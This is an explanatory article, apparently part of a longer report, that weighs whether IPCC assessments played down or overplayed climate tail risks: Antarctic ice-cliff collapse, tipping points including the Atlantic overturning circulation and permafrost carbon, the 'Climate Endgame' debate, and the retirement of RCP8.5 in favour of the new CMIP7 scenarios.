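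Glaciologists were already divided about how seriously to take the idea. When Science Feedback asked several to review a magazine article on Antarctica's "doomsday glaciers", Jan Lenaerts of the University of Colorado called the article dire but mostly correct. Mauri Pelto of Nichols College objected that it emphasised the high-end scenarios and ignored how unusual collapsing cliffs are today.

In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 simulations using an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the ice model, which let them try far more combinations of settings than DeConto and Pollard could run. Some combinations reproduced the ancient sea levels and the ice loss of 1992–2017 without any cliff collapse. Without cliff collapse, the 95th percentile for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 was below 43 cm in every scenario. This removed the main reason for thinking that cliffs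 must have collapsed in the past, though it did not prove that they can't collapse.

DeConto's estimates fell too. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a new version in which ice shelves broke up later but ice cliffs could retreat faster. Their median estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise under very high emissions was 34 cm by 2100, about a third of the 2016 figure. They still projected more than 9 metres by 2300.

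Mathieu Morlighem of Dartmouth College and colleagues then tested the theory on Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. They used three ice-sheet models with a calving rule based on the physics of how cliffs fail, and removed all the floating ice at once. None of the models produced a runaway collapse of the cliff this century. They then forced the glacier back into deeper water to expose a taller cliff, but the ice sped up and thinned so quickly that the cliff became lower and stabilised. According to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), they concluded that a rapid collapse of this kind is highly unlikely this century. Thwaites could still retreat through a different process, marine ice-sheet instability.

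Van de Wal and colleagues think the most important unknown is when the ice shelves will collapse, because neither instability can progress far while a strong shelf holds the glacier back. Their high-end estimate, meant for people who plan sea defences, is a rise of up to 1.6 metres by 2100 with 5°C of warming. That is lower than the 95th percentile from Bamber's experts but well above the IPCC's likely range.

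Research published in 2025 suggested that the danger depends less on a single dramatic mechanism than it had seemed. Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria, a small glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula, lost about 8 km of grounded ice in two months of 2022, far faster than any other retreat on record. They think the glacier had thinned over a flat bed until a large area floated almost at once and broke up, a process distinct from the two classic instabilities. Other glaciologists doubt that the ice was grounded. Chris Stokes and colleagues reviewed evidence from past climates, satellites and models, and argued that even today's warming, if it lasts, could commit the world to several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries.

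Leaving ice cliffs out of the likely range now looks wiser than it did in 2019. If the IPCC had adopted the 2016 figure as its central estimate, that estimate would have been about 70 cm higher than the one the same modellers obtained five years later. The 2007 omission looks worse in hindsight, because satellites had already observed the missing process, faster ice flow. Later reports had to raise the range once models could include it. Neither case justified giving no figure for the tail. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last until 2100 needs to know whether to allow for 1 metre or 2, and a rough estimate with low confidence is more useful to her than being told not to rule anything out.

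## Were tipping points played down?

Other parts of the climate system besides ice sheets might also change abruptly or permanently. Ocean currents could stop, forests could die back, and thawing soils could release carbon that froze thousands of years ago. In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter and six colleagues wrote that in 2001 the IPCC thought such changes likely only above 5°C of warming, while its latest reports suggested that some could begin between 1°C and 2°C. If that is right, governments spent years planning around a danger that seemed far off. The estimated threshold did fall, but partly because the IPCC changed what it counted, and estimates for Atlantic currents have hardly changed.

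### From "large-scale discontinuities" to tipping points

The IPCC has warned of "surprises" and irreversible change since its First Assessment Report, according to *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of its joint workshop with the World Climate Research Programme. The Third Assessment of 2001 made "large-scale discontinuities" one of its five "reasons for concern". Its examples included a slower Atlantic circulation, large losses of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica, and carbon from thawing permafrost. It said the likelihood of many of these changes was not well known but was "probably very low". This is fair evidence for the critics, because there is little basis for calling a likelihood very low when it is not well known.

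A diagram nicknamed "burning embers" showed each risk turning from white to red as temperature rose. The Fourth Assessment of 2007 left out an updated version in which several risks started at lower temperatures. Joel Smith, Stephen Schneider and colleagues published it separately in 2009. The 2007 synthesis report did give governments the conclusion in words, calling the reasons for concern "stronger".

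Later reports kept lowering the temperature threshold. The Fifth Assessment rated the risk from large-scale changes as high once warming since pre-industrial times exceeded about 3.6°C. A 2018 special report put the threshold at about 2.5°C, and the Sixth Assessment put it between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. But the Fifth Assessment also counted damage to coral reefs and Arctic ecosystems, which the Third had not listed as discontinuities. Adding more fragile systems lowers the temperature at which the first one fails, even if the estimates for the others haven't changed.

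Estimates for individual systems avoid that problem. In 2008 Lenton and colleagues drew up a list of "tipping elements" from the literature and expert judgement. They warned that smooth projections could give society "a false sense of security". David Armstrong McKay and colleagues revised the list in 2022 after reviewing more than 200 papers. The table adds half a degree to the 2008 figures, which measured warming relative to the climate of the 1980s and 1990s.

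| System | Threshold, 2008 | Best estimate, 2022 | Range, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5–2.5°C | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 3.5–5.5°C | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | Not listed | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5°C | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 3.5–5.5°C | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C |
| Southern boreal forest | 3.5–5.5°C | 4.0°C | 1.4–5.0°C |
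| Widespread permafrost collapse | No clear threshold | 4.0°C | 3.0–6.0°C |

The large drop in estimated threshold is for West Antarctica. For the Amazon and the Atlantic, the best estimates stayed inside the old ranges while the uncertainty grew. The 2022 list removed Arctic summer sea ice, which shrinks roughly in proportion to warming and has no point after which the loss sustains itself.

The Sixth Assessment was more reserved than Armstrong McKay and colleagues a year later. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points*, the assessment gave Amazon dieback a low likelihood this century because only some models produce it. For West Antarctica, the relevant chapter cited many studies in which 2°C to 3°C of warming commits the whole ice sheet to melting, yet its opening summary found only limited evidence of irreversible loss below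 3°C. That wording describes how many studies exist, but a hurried reader could take it to mean the ice is safe up to 3°C.

### How the Atlantic circulation could stop

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser, sinks, and returns south at depth. Melting ice and heavier rainfall dilute the northern water, so it sinks less readily. The circulation then slows and brings less salt from the tropics, which makes the northern water even fresher and slows the circulation further.

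The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that this salt feedback could give the ocean two stable states. In a stripped-down version of his model, the temperature difference between north and south drives the flow with a fixed strength of 1, and a difference in salt, s, opposes it. The flow is therefore q = 1 − s. In a steady state the flow must carry fresh water away as fast as it arrives. If F is the rate of arrival, F = q × s, or

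F = q(1 − q)

With no fresh water, the flow is 1. It weakens gradually as F rises, to 0.8 at F = 0.16 and 0.6 at F = 0.24. The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when the flow is 0.5. If F rises any further, no steady northward flow is possible, and the model's circulation abruptly collapses into a weak reversed one. Reducing F to 0.24 does not restore the northward flow, because the weak state is stable there too, and F would have to fall to zero.

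The real ocean has winds, eddies and sea ice, which could move the threshold or remove it. If the circulation stopped, the damage would be severe. Keating's Carbon Brief explainer, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, describes a 2025 study in which winter extremes approached −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo, even with a medium level of global warming. Other studies find large shifts in the monsoons.

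### What the reports said about the Atlantic

The Fourth and Fifth Assessments both called an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely" (at most 10%). The Fifth added that it could not rule out a collapse after 2100 if warming was large and lasting.

In 2021 the IPCC's Sixth Assessment had only "medium confidence" that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, down from "high". *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* points out that none of the latest generation of climate models showed an abrupt collapse this century. The IPCC lowered its confidence anyway because the models tend to make the circulation too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland. Weakening a reassuring conclusion that every model supported is the opposite of what the least-drama hypothesis predicts.

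The change left governments without a numerical probability in the summary. According to climatetippingpoints.info's reading, the full volume still rates an abrupt collapse very unlikely before 2100, but the summary gives only "medium confidence".

The summary's statement is also narrow. The IPCC defines "abrupt" as a change that takes three decades or less, but recent modelling suggests that the circulation could take a century to wind down after passing its tipping point. A circulation that tipped in 2065 and stopped in 2165 would therefore be consistent with the statement. In the summary of its 2019 special report on the ocean, the IPCC had looked further ahead and told governments that a collapse by 2300 was about as likely as not with high emissions. It left that out of the summary of the physical-science volume two years later. The critics can point to this specific omission, but it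 affected only the finding's prominence, since the IPCC had already published it.

The IPCC's findings on whether the Atlantic overturning circulation had already weakened changed from report to report. The Fifth Assessment found no observational evidence of a long-term decline. The 2019 report had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since 1850–1900, and the Sixth Assessment had low confidence that it weakened in the twentieth century. Continuous measurements began only in 2004. They show a decline of about 1 sverdrup (a million cubic metres of water per second) per decade, from a flow of about 17 sverdrups, but Keating cites research suggesting that scientists will need data until at least 2033 to separate human influence from natural swings. A 2025 reconstruction based on the heat passing between sea and air also cast doubt on the past decline, though Swissinfo's *How a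 Swiss-US study challenges what we know about the Gulf Stream* notes that the reconstruction also has large uncertainties.

### Trying to put a date on it

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to avoid the models' weaknesses by using only observations. They took sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, subtracted twice the global average warming, and used the remainder as a proxy for the circulation's strength.

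A system near a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances. If the force pulling it back to normal halves, the same random disturbances produce swings with twice the variance, and each month's value resembles the previous month's more closely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated both signals in 50-year windows and found that both had been above the normal range since about 1970. They then extrapolated to a tipping date by assuming that the circulation would tip in roughly the way Stommel's model does and that the pressure on it was growing at a steady rate.

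Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint put the collapse at 2057, with a 95% range of 2034 to 2128, and the published paper gave a range of 2025 to 2095. They later used *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), an archive of their data and code, to report two coding errors, and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025). Keating gives the range as 2037 to 2109, which presumably includes the correction.

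Critics objected more to the assumptions than to the code. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter said the instability might mean only that the sites where water sinks are shifting. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the old temperature records and in the method, and reported tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. One of them, Niklas Boers, had found signs in 2021 that the circulation was losing stability. He still thinks it is, but says no one can use such signs to predict a tipping date. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in climate models are jumps between two stable states, as the method requires.

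Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) looked for a signal grounded in physics. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, they made the circulation collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water. They found that the statistical signals depended on which years before the collapse they analysed. They proposed instead to watch how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, and concluded that the real ocean was "on route to tipping". But Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), including Dijkstra, acknowledge in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* that this indicator relies on the assumption that the ocean changes slowly enough to stay near equilibrium.

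An experiment in the newer paper shows that the strength of the flow is a poor guide to whether it will collapse. Börner and colleagues started two runs of an ocean model from almost identical states, with flows of 7.6 and 7.2 sverdrups. Both flows fell below 4 sverdrups within five years. One eventually returned to a strong circulation of about 21 sverdrups, and the other collapsed. An observer watching only the flow could not have told the two runs apart in those first years. The model had a fixed atmosphere and fixed sea ice, so these numbers do not carry over to the real Atlantic.

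The IPCC could not have used a collapse date published in 2023 in its 2021 report, and it would have been wrong to adopt that date anyway. Boers's 2021 paper came out about six months after the report's literature cutoff. The early-warning studies do not show that the IPCC ignored evidence in the Sixth Assessment, but they are a reason for the next assessment to discuss loss of stability separately from the timing of a collapse.

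### The open letter and the models since

In 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to Nordic ministers that the risk of a major change in the Atlantic circulation had been "greatly underestimated". The IPCC had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, which the scientists found far from reassuring. They thought it even more likely than a collapse this century that the circulation would pass its tipping point by 2100 and stop in the next century. Modelling published since then has supported both their view and the IPCC's.

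Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models in 2025 with extreme greenhouse warming or extreme amounts of fresh water. In every case some Atlantic circulation survived, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface, and water has to sink somewhere to replace it. They called a collapse this century unlikely. That finding depends on the definition of collapse, which a later correction set at a flow below 6 sverdrups. Another 2025 study, by David Bonan and colleagues, projected a weakening of only 18% to 43% by 2100 across all emissions scenarios. According to Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change*, models with a stronger circulation today also have a deeper one. Warming and fresh water penetrate further down in these models and slow the circulation more, so models whose circulation starts too strong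 exaggerate the decline.

Valentin Portmann and colleagues used a similar idea in April 2026 and got a more worrying answer. They gave more weight to models that matched several observations, including temperature and salinity. According to Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster*, they found that models make the South Atlantic too fresh and the North Atlantic too cold. In the intermediate emissions scenario, the raw models projected a weakening of 32%, give or take 37 percentage points. The weighted estimate was 51%, give or take 8.

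Both studies correct models against observations, but their ranges barely touch. The second study's narrow margin reflects how closely the weighted models agree and doesn't account for any error they all share. For now, it would be safer for an assessment to give both ranges than to choose the newer one.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the longest simulations. Most climate simulations stop at 2100, but Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined runs that continue for centuries. Drijfhout said in a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) that the circulation shut down after 2100 in all the high-emission runs and in some with intermediate or low emissions. Extrapolating to models without such long runs, the team estimated that the circulation would eventually shut down in about 70% of cases with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25%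 with low emissions. They argued that the Seventh Assessment should stop treating a collapse as a low-likelihood event.

Armstrong McKay urges caution about these percentages in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026). They are shares of models, and the models share code and leave out the same processes, so 37% of models is not a 37% chance in the real world. The percentages also include models in which the flow declines steadily to almost nothing without tipping. Channel 4 News confused matters further by reporting a more than 50% chance of a catastrophic slowdown this century, when Portmann's 51% was the size of the expected weakening. The probability came from Stefan Rahmstorf, who signed the open letter. Based on his own judgement of several studies, he told the *Guardian* that he once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and now put it at "more than 50%", as *Atlantic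 current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* reports.

Other experts would give a lower figure. *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that Philip Holden of the Open University and colleagues estimated a 10% to 23% chance that the AMOC would collapse even if warming stopped today. *The ocean current that warms Europe may be more resilient than feared* (Voosen, 2026) reports on new data that suggest a lower risk.

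Researchers have also tested one of the main complaints about IPCC models, that they leave out meltwater. Adding meltwater weakened the circulation by up to 40% more by 2300 in a high-emissions scenario but had little effect before 2100, according to ICCI's *Greenland Meltwater Increases Future AMOC Weakening* (2026). So leaving it out probably did not cause the models to miss a collapse this century.

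The temperature at which the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses may depend on how fast the planet warms, so looking for a single threshold may be a mistake. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 0.5 parts per million a year. The circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming because the deep ocean had time to adjust. With faster increases, it collapsed at around 2°C. Carbon dioxide is now rising by more than 2 parts per million a year. If the result holds in other models, the range of 1.4°C to 8°C that Armstrong McKay and colleagues gave in 2022 may partly reflect different speeds of warming, and more research on the threshold alone might not narrow it much.

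### Carbon from thawing permafrost

Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, about twice as much as the atmosphere. When it thaws, microbes turn some of that carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming. The critics are right that the models behind the Fifth Assessment's warming projections left out permafrost carbon, although the report separately estimated, with low confidence, that 50 to 250 billion tonnes would be released by 2100 in the highest emissions scenario.

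A few models in the Sixth Assessment included some permafrost thaw, but the IPCC still relied mainly on separate land models. It estimated that each degree of global warming would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100, with a range of 3 to 41. At 3°C that is 54 billion tonnes, or about five years of current human emissions. According to climatetippingpoints.info, 200 billion tonnes from dying tropical forests would add about 0.3°C, and by the same ratio 54 billion tonnes would add about 0.08°C. Methane would add a little more. In the IPCC's extreme case of 240 billion tonnes, the extra warming is nearly 0.4°C.

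These estimates mostly assume that the ground thaws gradually from the top. Where it contains a lot of ice, it can slump or turn into a lake within years, exposing deep soil. Merritt Turetsky and colleagues estimated in 2020 that such abrupt thaw, on less than a fifth of the permafrost area, could affect the climate about as much as gradual thaw everywhere. Doubling the estimate for 3°C of warming gives less than 0.2°C of extra warming, compared with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C for total warming in the intermediate scenario.

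The IPCC had also made some allowance for these emissions outside its main projections. In 2018 it cut the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before reaching a temperature limit, by 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to cover feedbacks it could not calculate. The Sixth Assessment replaced this rough deduction with 26 ± 97 billion tonnes per degree of warming for permafrost and several other feedbacks. The new budgets were about the same as the old ones. Leaving these emissions out of the main projections made those projections slightly too low for this century, but thawed soil would keep releasing carbon long after 2100.

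### Is "tipping point" a useful idea?

Some scientists think the IPCC should use the term "tipping point" less. In *"Tipping Points" Confuse and Can Distract from Urgent Climate Action* (2024), Robert Kopp and colleagues argue that it lumps together processes with little in common. A coral reef can die in a few hot summers, while Greenland's ice sheet would take thousands of years to melt. Kopp and colleagues would rather describe each change directly, as abrupt, irreversible or both.

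They also doubt that uncertain thresholds motivate people to act. An experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg supports them. Players contributing money to prevent a shared loss usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much was needed and usually failed when they knew only a range. A threshold somewhere between 1.4°C and 8°C gives negotiators little to aim for. Some people may also conclude that action isn't urgent before the threshold or is pointless after it.

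The experts at the Paris workshop shared part of this concern. According to WCRP and IPCC, they found the Sixth Assessment's definition vague and open to conflicting uses, and noted that many systems have several thresholds. They kept the idea but proposed to define the system that tips and to require that the change be self-reinforcing. That seems the better course, because damage per degree leaves out the kind of risk shown in Stommel's model, where adding slightly too much fresh water stops the flow and removing the excess does not restart it.

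Kopp's co-authors include Michael Oppenheimer, who in 2007 had accused the IPCC of neglecting extreme sea-level rise. A scientist can therefore think that assessments understated tail risks and also want less talk of tipping points, because the first view is mostly about evidence and the second is about communication.

In the Atlantic dispute, differences in emphasis are easy to confuse with differences in projections. Baker stressed that a collapse was unlikely, though the circulation in his models weakened by about 54% over 90 years of extreme warming. Portmann's weighted models showed a 51% weakening by 2100, and he stressed that the tipping point was closer. Much of that difference is emphasis. But Portmann's figure is for an intermediate scenario, so he expects a similar loss from much less warming, and only better models and longer measurements can show whether he is right. In Live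 Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, Chidichimo, who studies the circulation, says that too much attention to collapse may not help because a slowdown is already affecting people, a view that doesn't depend on how likely a collapse is.

The Sixth Assessment's caution about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation still looks reasonable for the years up to 2100. It is harder to defend for later centuries, because the 2021 summary dropped the 2019 finding about 2300. Emissions this century could determine whether the circulation collapses, even if the collapse itself came much later. In November 2025, Iceland's climate minister said the country had made a possible collapse a national security concern.

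## Has research neglected high warming or given it too much weight?

Many of the worst outcomes, such as the loss of the Amazon and several metres of sea-level rise, become more likely if the world warms by 3°C or 4°C above pre-industrial levels. Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues say researchers have neglected warming of this size. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie say researchers have spent far too much effort on an emissions scenario that was never likely to come true. Each group cites word counts from IPCC reports that support its view.

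### Counting temperatures

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) used an automated search to count how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming, then compared the counts with how probable each level was. It found that warming of 1.5°C and 2°C appeared far more often than its probability justified, while warming of 3°C and above was "severely neglected". But estimating the probability of 3°C of warming requires an assumption about future emissions, and the IPCC declines to say which emissions are likely. A researcher who expects high emissions will therefore find more neglect in the same word counts than one who expects low emissions.

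A second study avoided most of that problem by comparing the reports with each other. In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn and colleagues (2022) found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The Fifth and Sixth concentrated on lower temperatures. In the Sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2°C, and 49% were of 1.5°C alone. Leaving out the special report on 1.5°C lowered the 1.5°C share only to 45%.

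The search picked up any number followed by "°C", including local temperatures and estimates of climate sensitivity. There were about 11,000 mentions, so the team read a random sample of 60 for each temperature. For temperatures up to 4°C, about 70% to 90% of the mentions were about global warming. Above 4°C, only 10% to 40% were, and many of those described the distant past. The true share of high warming is therefore even smaller than in the raw count.

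Jehn and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the Paris Agreement of 2015. The shift began earlier, with the Fifth Assessment of 2013 and 2014, but governments had already adopted a 2°C limit in 2010, so a political target could still explain it. That explanation would also mean the count partly measures how often authors discuss targets. An author who writes about "policies to keep warming below 2°C" adds to the count for 2°C without studying what a world at 2°C would be like.

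### "Climate Endgame"

Kemp co-wrote both text-mining studies and used their results in "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper that called for research on how climate change could kill a large part of humanity. Kemp and colleagues blamed the neglect on the Paris targets, scientists' dislike of drama, and the difficulty of assessing complicated risks. They also proposed definitions, because people use "catastrophic" to mean very different things.

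| Term | Meaning in "Climate Endgame" |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3°C or more by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within a given period |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% |
| Latent risk | A danger that is dormant under some conditions and active under others |
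| Endgame territory | Warming and social fragility severe enough to make climate change a plausible and significant contributor to the risk of human extinction |

Kemp and colleagues admit that the 10% and 25% thresholds are partly arbitrary. A quarter of today's population is about two billion people.

They give four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Lost harvests, lost land and economic damage could combine until many systems failed together, as banks did in 2007–2008. And a society strained by warming might be unable to recover from an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

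Some of their figures show that the danger could rise steeply. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara. By 2070 that could be two billion, if emissions are fairly high and population grows quickly. But much more would have to happen between a bad maize harvest and the death of a quarter of humanity. Kemp and colleagues give no probability for that outcome, and say researchers have failed to study the steps that could lead to it. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict.

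Kemp and colleagues propose research on the climate's long-term behaviour under extreme warming, the routes to mass illness and death, and the fragility of societies, along with an "integrated catastrophe assessment" to combine the results with other global dangers. They also want an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of the 14 special reports published by then had covered. They acknowledge that the Sixth Assessment had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to draw on. That puts much of the blame on researchers and funders rather than on the IPCC. A special report could prompt scientists to write more papers on the subject, as the one on 1.5°C did.

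"Climate Endgame" argues that knowing the worst cases can "compel action", as studies of nuclear winter did in the 1980s. That may be true, but the argument may also make critics more suspicious. If scientists choose a subject partly because it will alarm people, others have some reason to check the results for exaggeration.

### Counting scenarios

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but denied that researchers had neglected high warming. All three have criticised the heavy use of RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario in the Fifth Assessment, and of SSP5-8.5, its successor in the Sixth. The IPCC's best estimate was that SSP5-8.5 would lead to 4.4°C of warming by 2081–2100, so heavy use of it would suggest that researchers had studied high warming a good deal.

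In their reply, Kemp, Xu and colleagues said the critics had counted how often two high scenarios, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5, appeared in the Sixth Assessment's volume on impacts, and called this a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. An emissions scenario describes only what people emit, and can lead to a range of temperatures. A study of wheat yields under SSP5-8.5 assumes extreme emissions, but may leave out whether a failed harvest leads to export bans, hunger or war. They cited the text-mining studies as better evidence, but did not say in the reply that Kemp had helped to write them.

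Both counts can be right because one covers mentions of temperatures and the other covers mentions of scenarios. Consider an invented sentence from an impacts report: "Holding warming to 1.5°C or 2°C would avoid most of the crop losses projected under SSP5-8.5." A search for temperatures would find two low values, while a search for scenarios would find only SSP5-8.5, the highest available. The same sentence could therefore be taken as evidence that researchers ignore high warming or that they study nothing else.

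Dates can cause the same confusion. The Sixth Assessment's best estimate of mid-century warming under SSP5-8.5 was 2.4°C, so a study of that scenario in 2050 combines extreme emissions with moderate warming.

The counts suggest that research may have most neglected the temperatures in the middle. Researchers write about 1.5°C and 2°C because governments have promised to stay below them, and they favor RCP8.5 because a large change is easier to detect against natural variation. Yet the world is heading for warming somewhere between the two. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates about a 90% chance that warming in 2100 will be between 2.2°C and 3.9°C if today's policies continue.

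### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four standard scenarios. It was a baseline, a scenario without climate policy, and its emissions were higher than in about 90% of the baselines then available. Global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued rapid growth seemed realistic. Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, who helped develop the scenarios, says in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

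Many scientists wrongly presented RCP8.5 as the likely result of doing nothing. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, partly blames poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. In 2021 Chris Field, who had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the "business-as-usual" description "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about this mislabelling was "a reasonable criticism".

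The main objection to the scenario's plausibility is its coal use. In 2017 Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi pointed out that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow five-fold by 2100, which they called exceptionally unlikely. Defenders answered that actual cumulative emissions still matched RCP8.5 better than any other scenario, and "Climate Endgame" repeats this. The argument is weak because the scenarios' cumulative emissions were still similar in 2020. Annual emissions are a better guide, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario.

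People still disagree about whether RCP8.5 became implausible or always was. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that it was a plausible future in 2010 and that the world has since "bent the curve" of emissions. Burgess and Pielke say it was never plausible. Hausfather and his co-authors tried to separate progress from exaggeration by using the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, as a fairer guess at where the world had been heading. Warming under today's policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C lower than under the average baseline. By that estimate, about 60% of the apparent improvement comes from starting with an extreme scenario. Nobody can know what would have happened without climate policy or cheap solar panels, but the estimate supports much of what Burgess and Pielke argue.

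### The scenarios for the next report

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues described the design of seven scenarios for the climate models that will inform the Seventh Assessment. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. They asked for a new High scenario with emissions "as high as plausible", in which governments abandon climate policies and clean technology advances slowly.

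Once the group released the data in September, Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. In the High scenario, people emit 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion under SSP5-8.5.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old, highest) | About 7,600 | 4.7°C |
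| SSP3-7.0 (old, second highest) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new, current policies) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very Low (new) | 310 | 1.6°C |
| SSP1-1.9 (old, lowest) | About 110 | 1.5°C |

The lowest scenarios moved up because emissions did not fall after 2020 as earlier versions had assumed. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C before falling. Van Vuuren told E&E News that losing the best case has left the world "in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago".

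Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that emissions could fall outside the range of their new scenarios, so the top one is not a limit on what could happen. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and assign no probabilities. They also left out damage from climate change, so that researchers who later calculate the damage won't count it twice. Economies in the High scenario therefore develop as if more than 3°C of warming did them no harm. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the scenarios don't include the kind of social breakdown Kemp worries about.

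In one respect the High scenario suits Kemp's agenda better than SSP5-8.5 did. SSP5-8.5 described a rich world with plenty of money for adaptation, whereas the High scenario describes a divided world of nationalism, trade barriers and regional conflict, where adaptation would be much harder. The scenario teams found that both kinds of world could produce similar emissions, and they preferred the divided one for studying impacts.

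### High emissions or a sensitive climate?

Very high warming could result from high emissions or from a strong climate response to them. The argument over RCP8.5 is only about emissions. Even if coal use does not grow fivefold, climate sensitivity could still be high, or forests and soils could absorb less carbon than expected.

In Hausfather's results, median warming in 2100 is 2.9°C under the Medium scenario. Moving to the High scenario adds 0.4°C. Keeping Medium emissions but moving to the 95th percentile of the climate's response adds 1°C, for a total of 3.9°C. Emissions mattered more under the old scenarios, where moving from today's policies to SSP5-8.5 would have added about 1.8°C. Now that the most extreme emissions look implausible, the climate's response is the larger source of uncertainty at the top of the range.

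An invented set of odds makes this clearer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that emissions follow the Medium scenario, a 10% chance that they follow High, and a 30% chance that they are low enough to make 4°C by 2100 almost impossible. Hausfather puts the chance of 4°C by 2100 at about 3% under Medium. Under High, his 90% range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C, and a smooth curve through it gives about a 13% chance of exceeding 4°C. The overall chance is then

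0.6 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 1.8% + 1.3% = 3.1%

In this example, well over half the risk of 4°C of warming comes from moderate emissions combined with a sensitive climate. A planner who looked only at the median of each scenario would conclude that 4°C could not happen this century.

Studies based on RCP8.5 can still help with that kind of risk, because many impacts depend on how warm it gets and not on why. If heat at 4°C makes outdoor work deadly, it does so whatever caused the warming. But the match is imperfect, because RCP8.5 puts far more carbon dioxide into the air than a moderate scenario with a sensitive climate, and the extra carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic and helps some crops grow. Researchers would do better to run moderate emissions through the more sensitive climate models and report the results by temperature.

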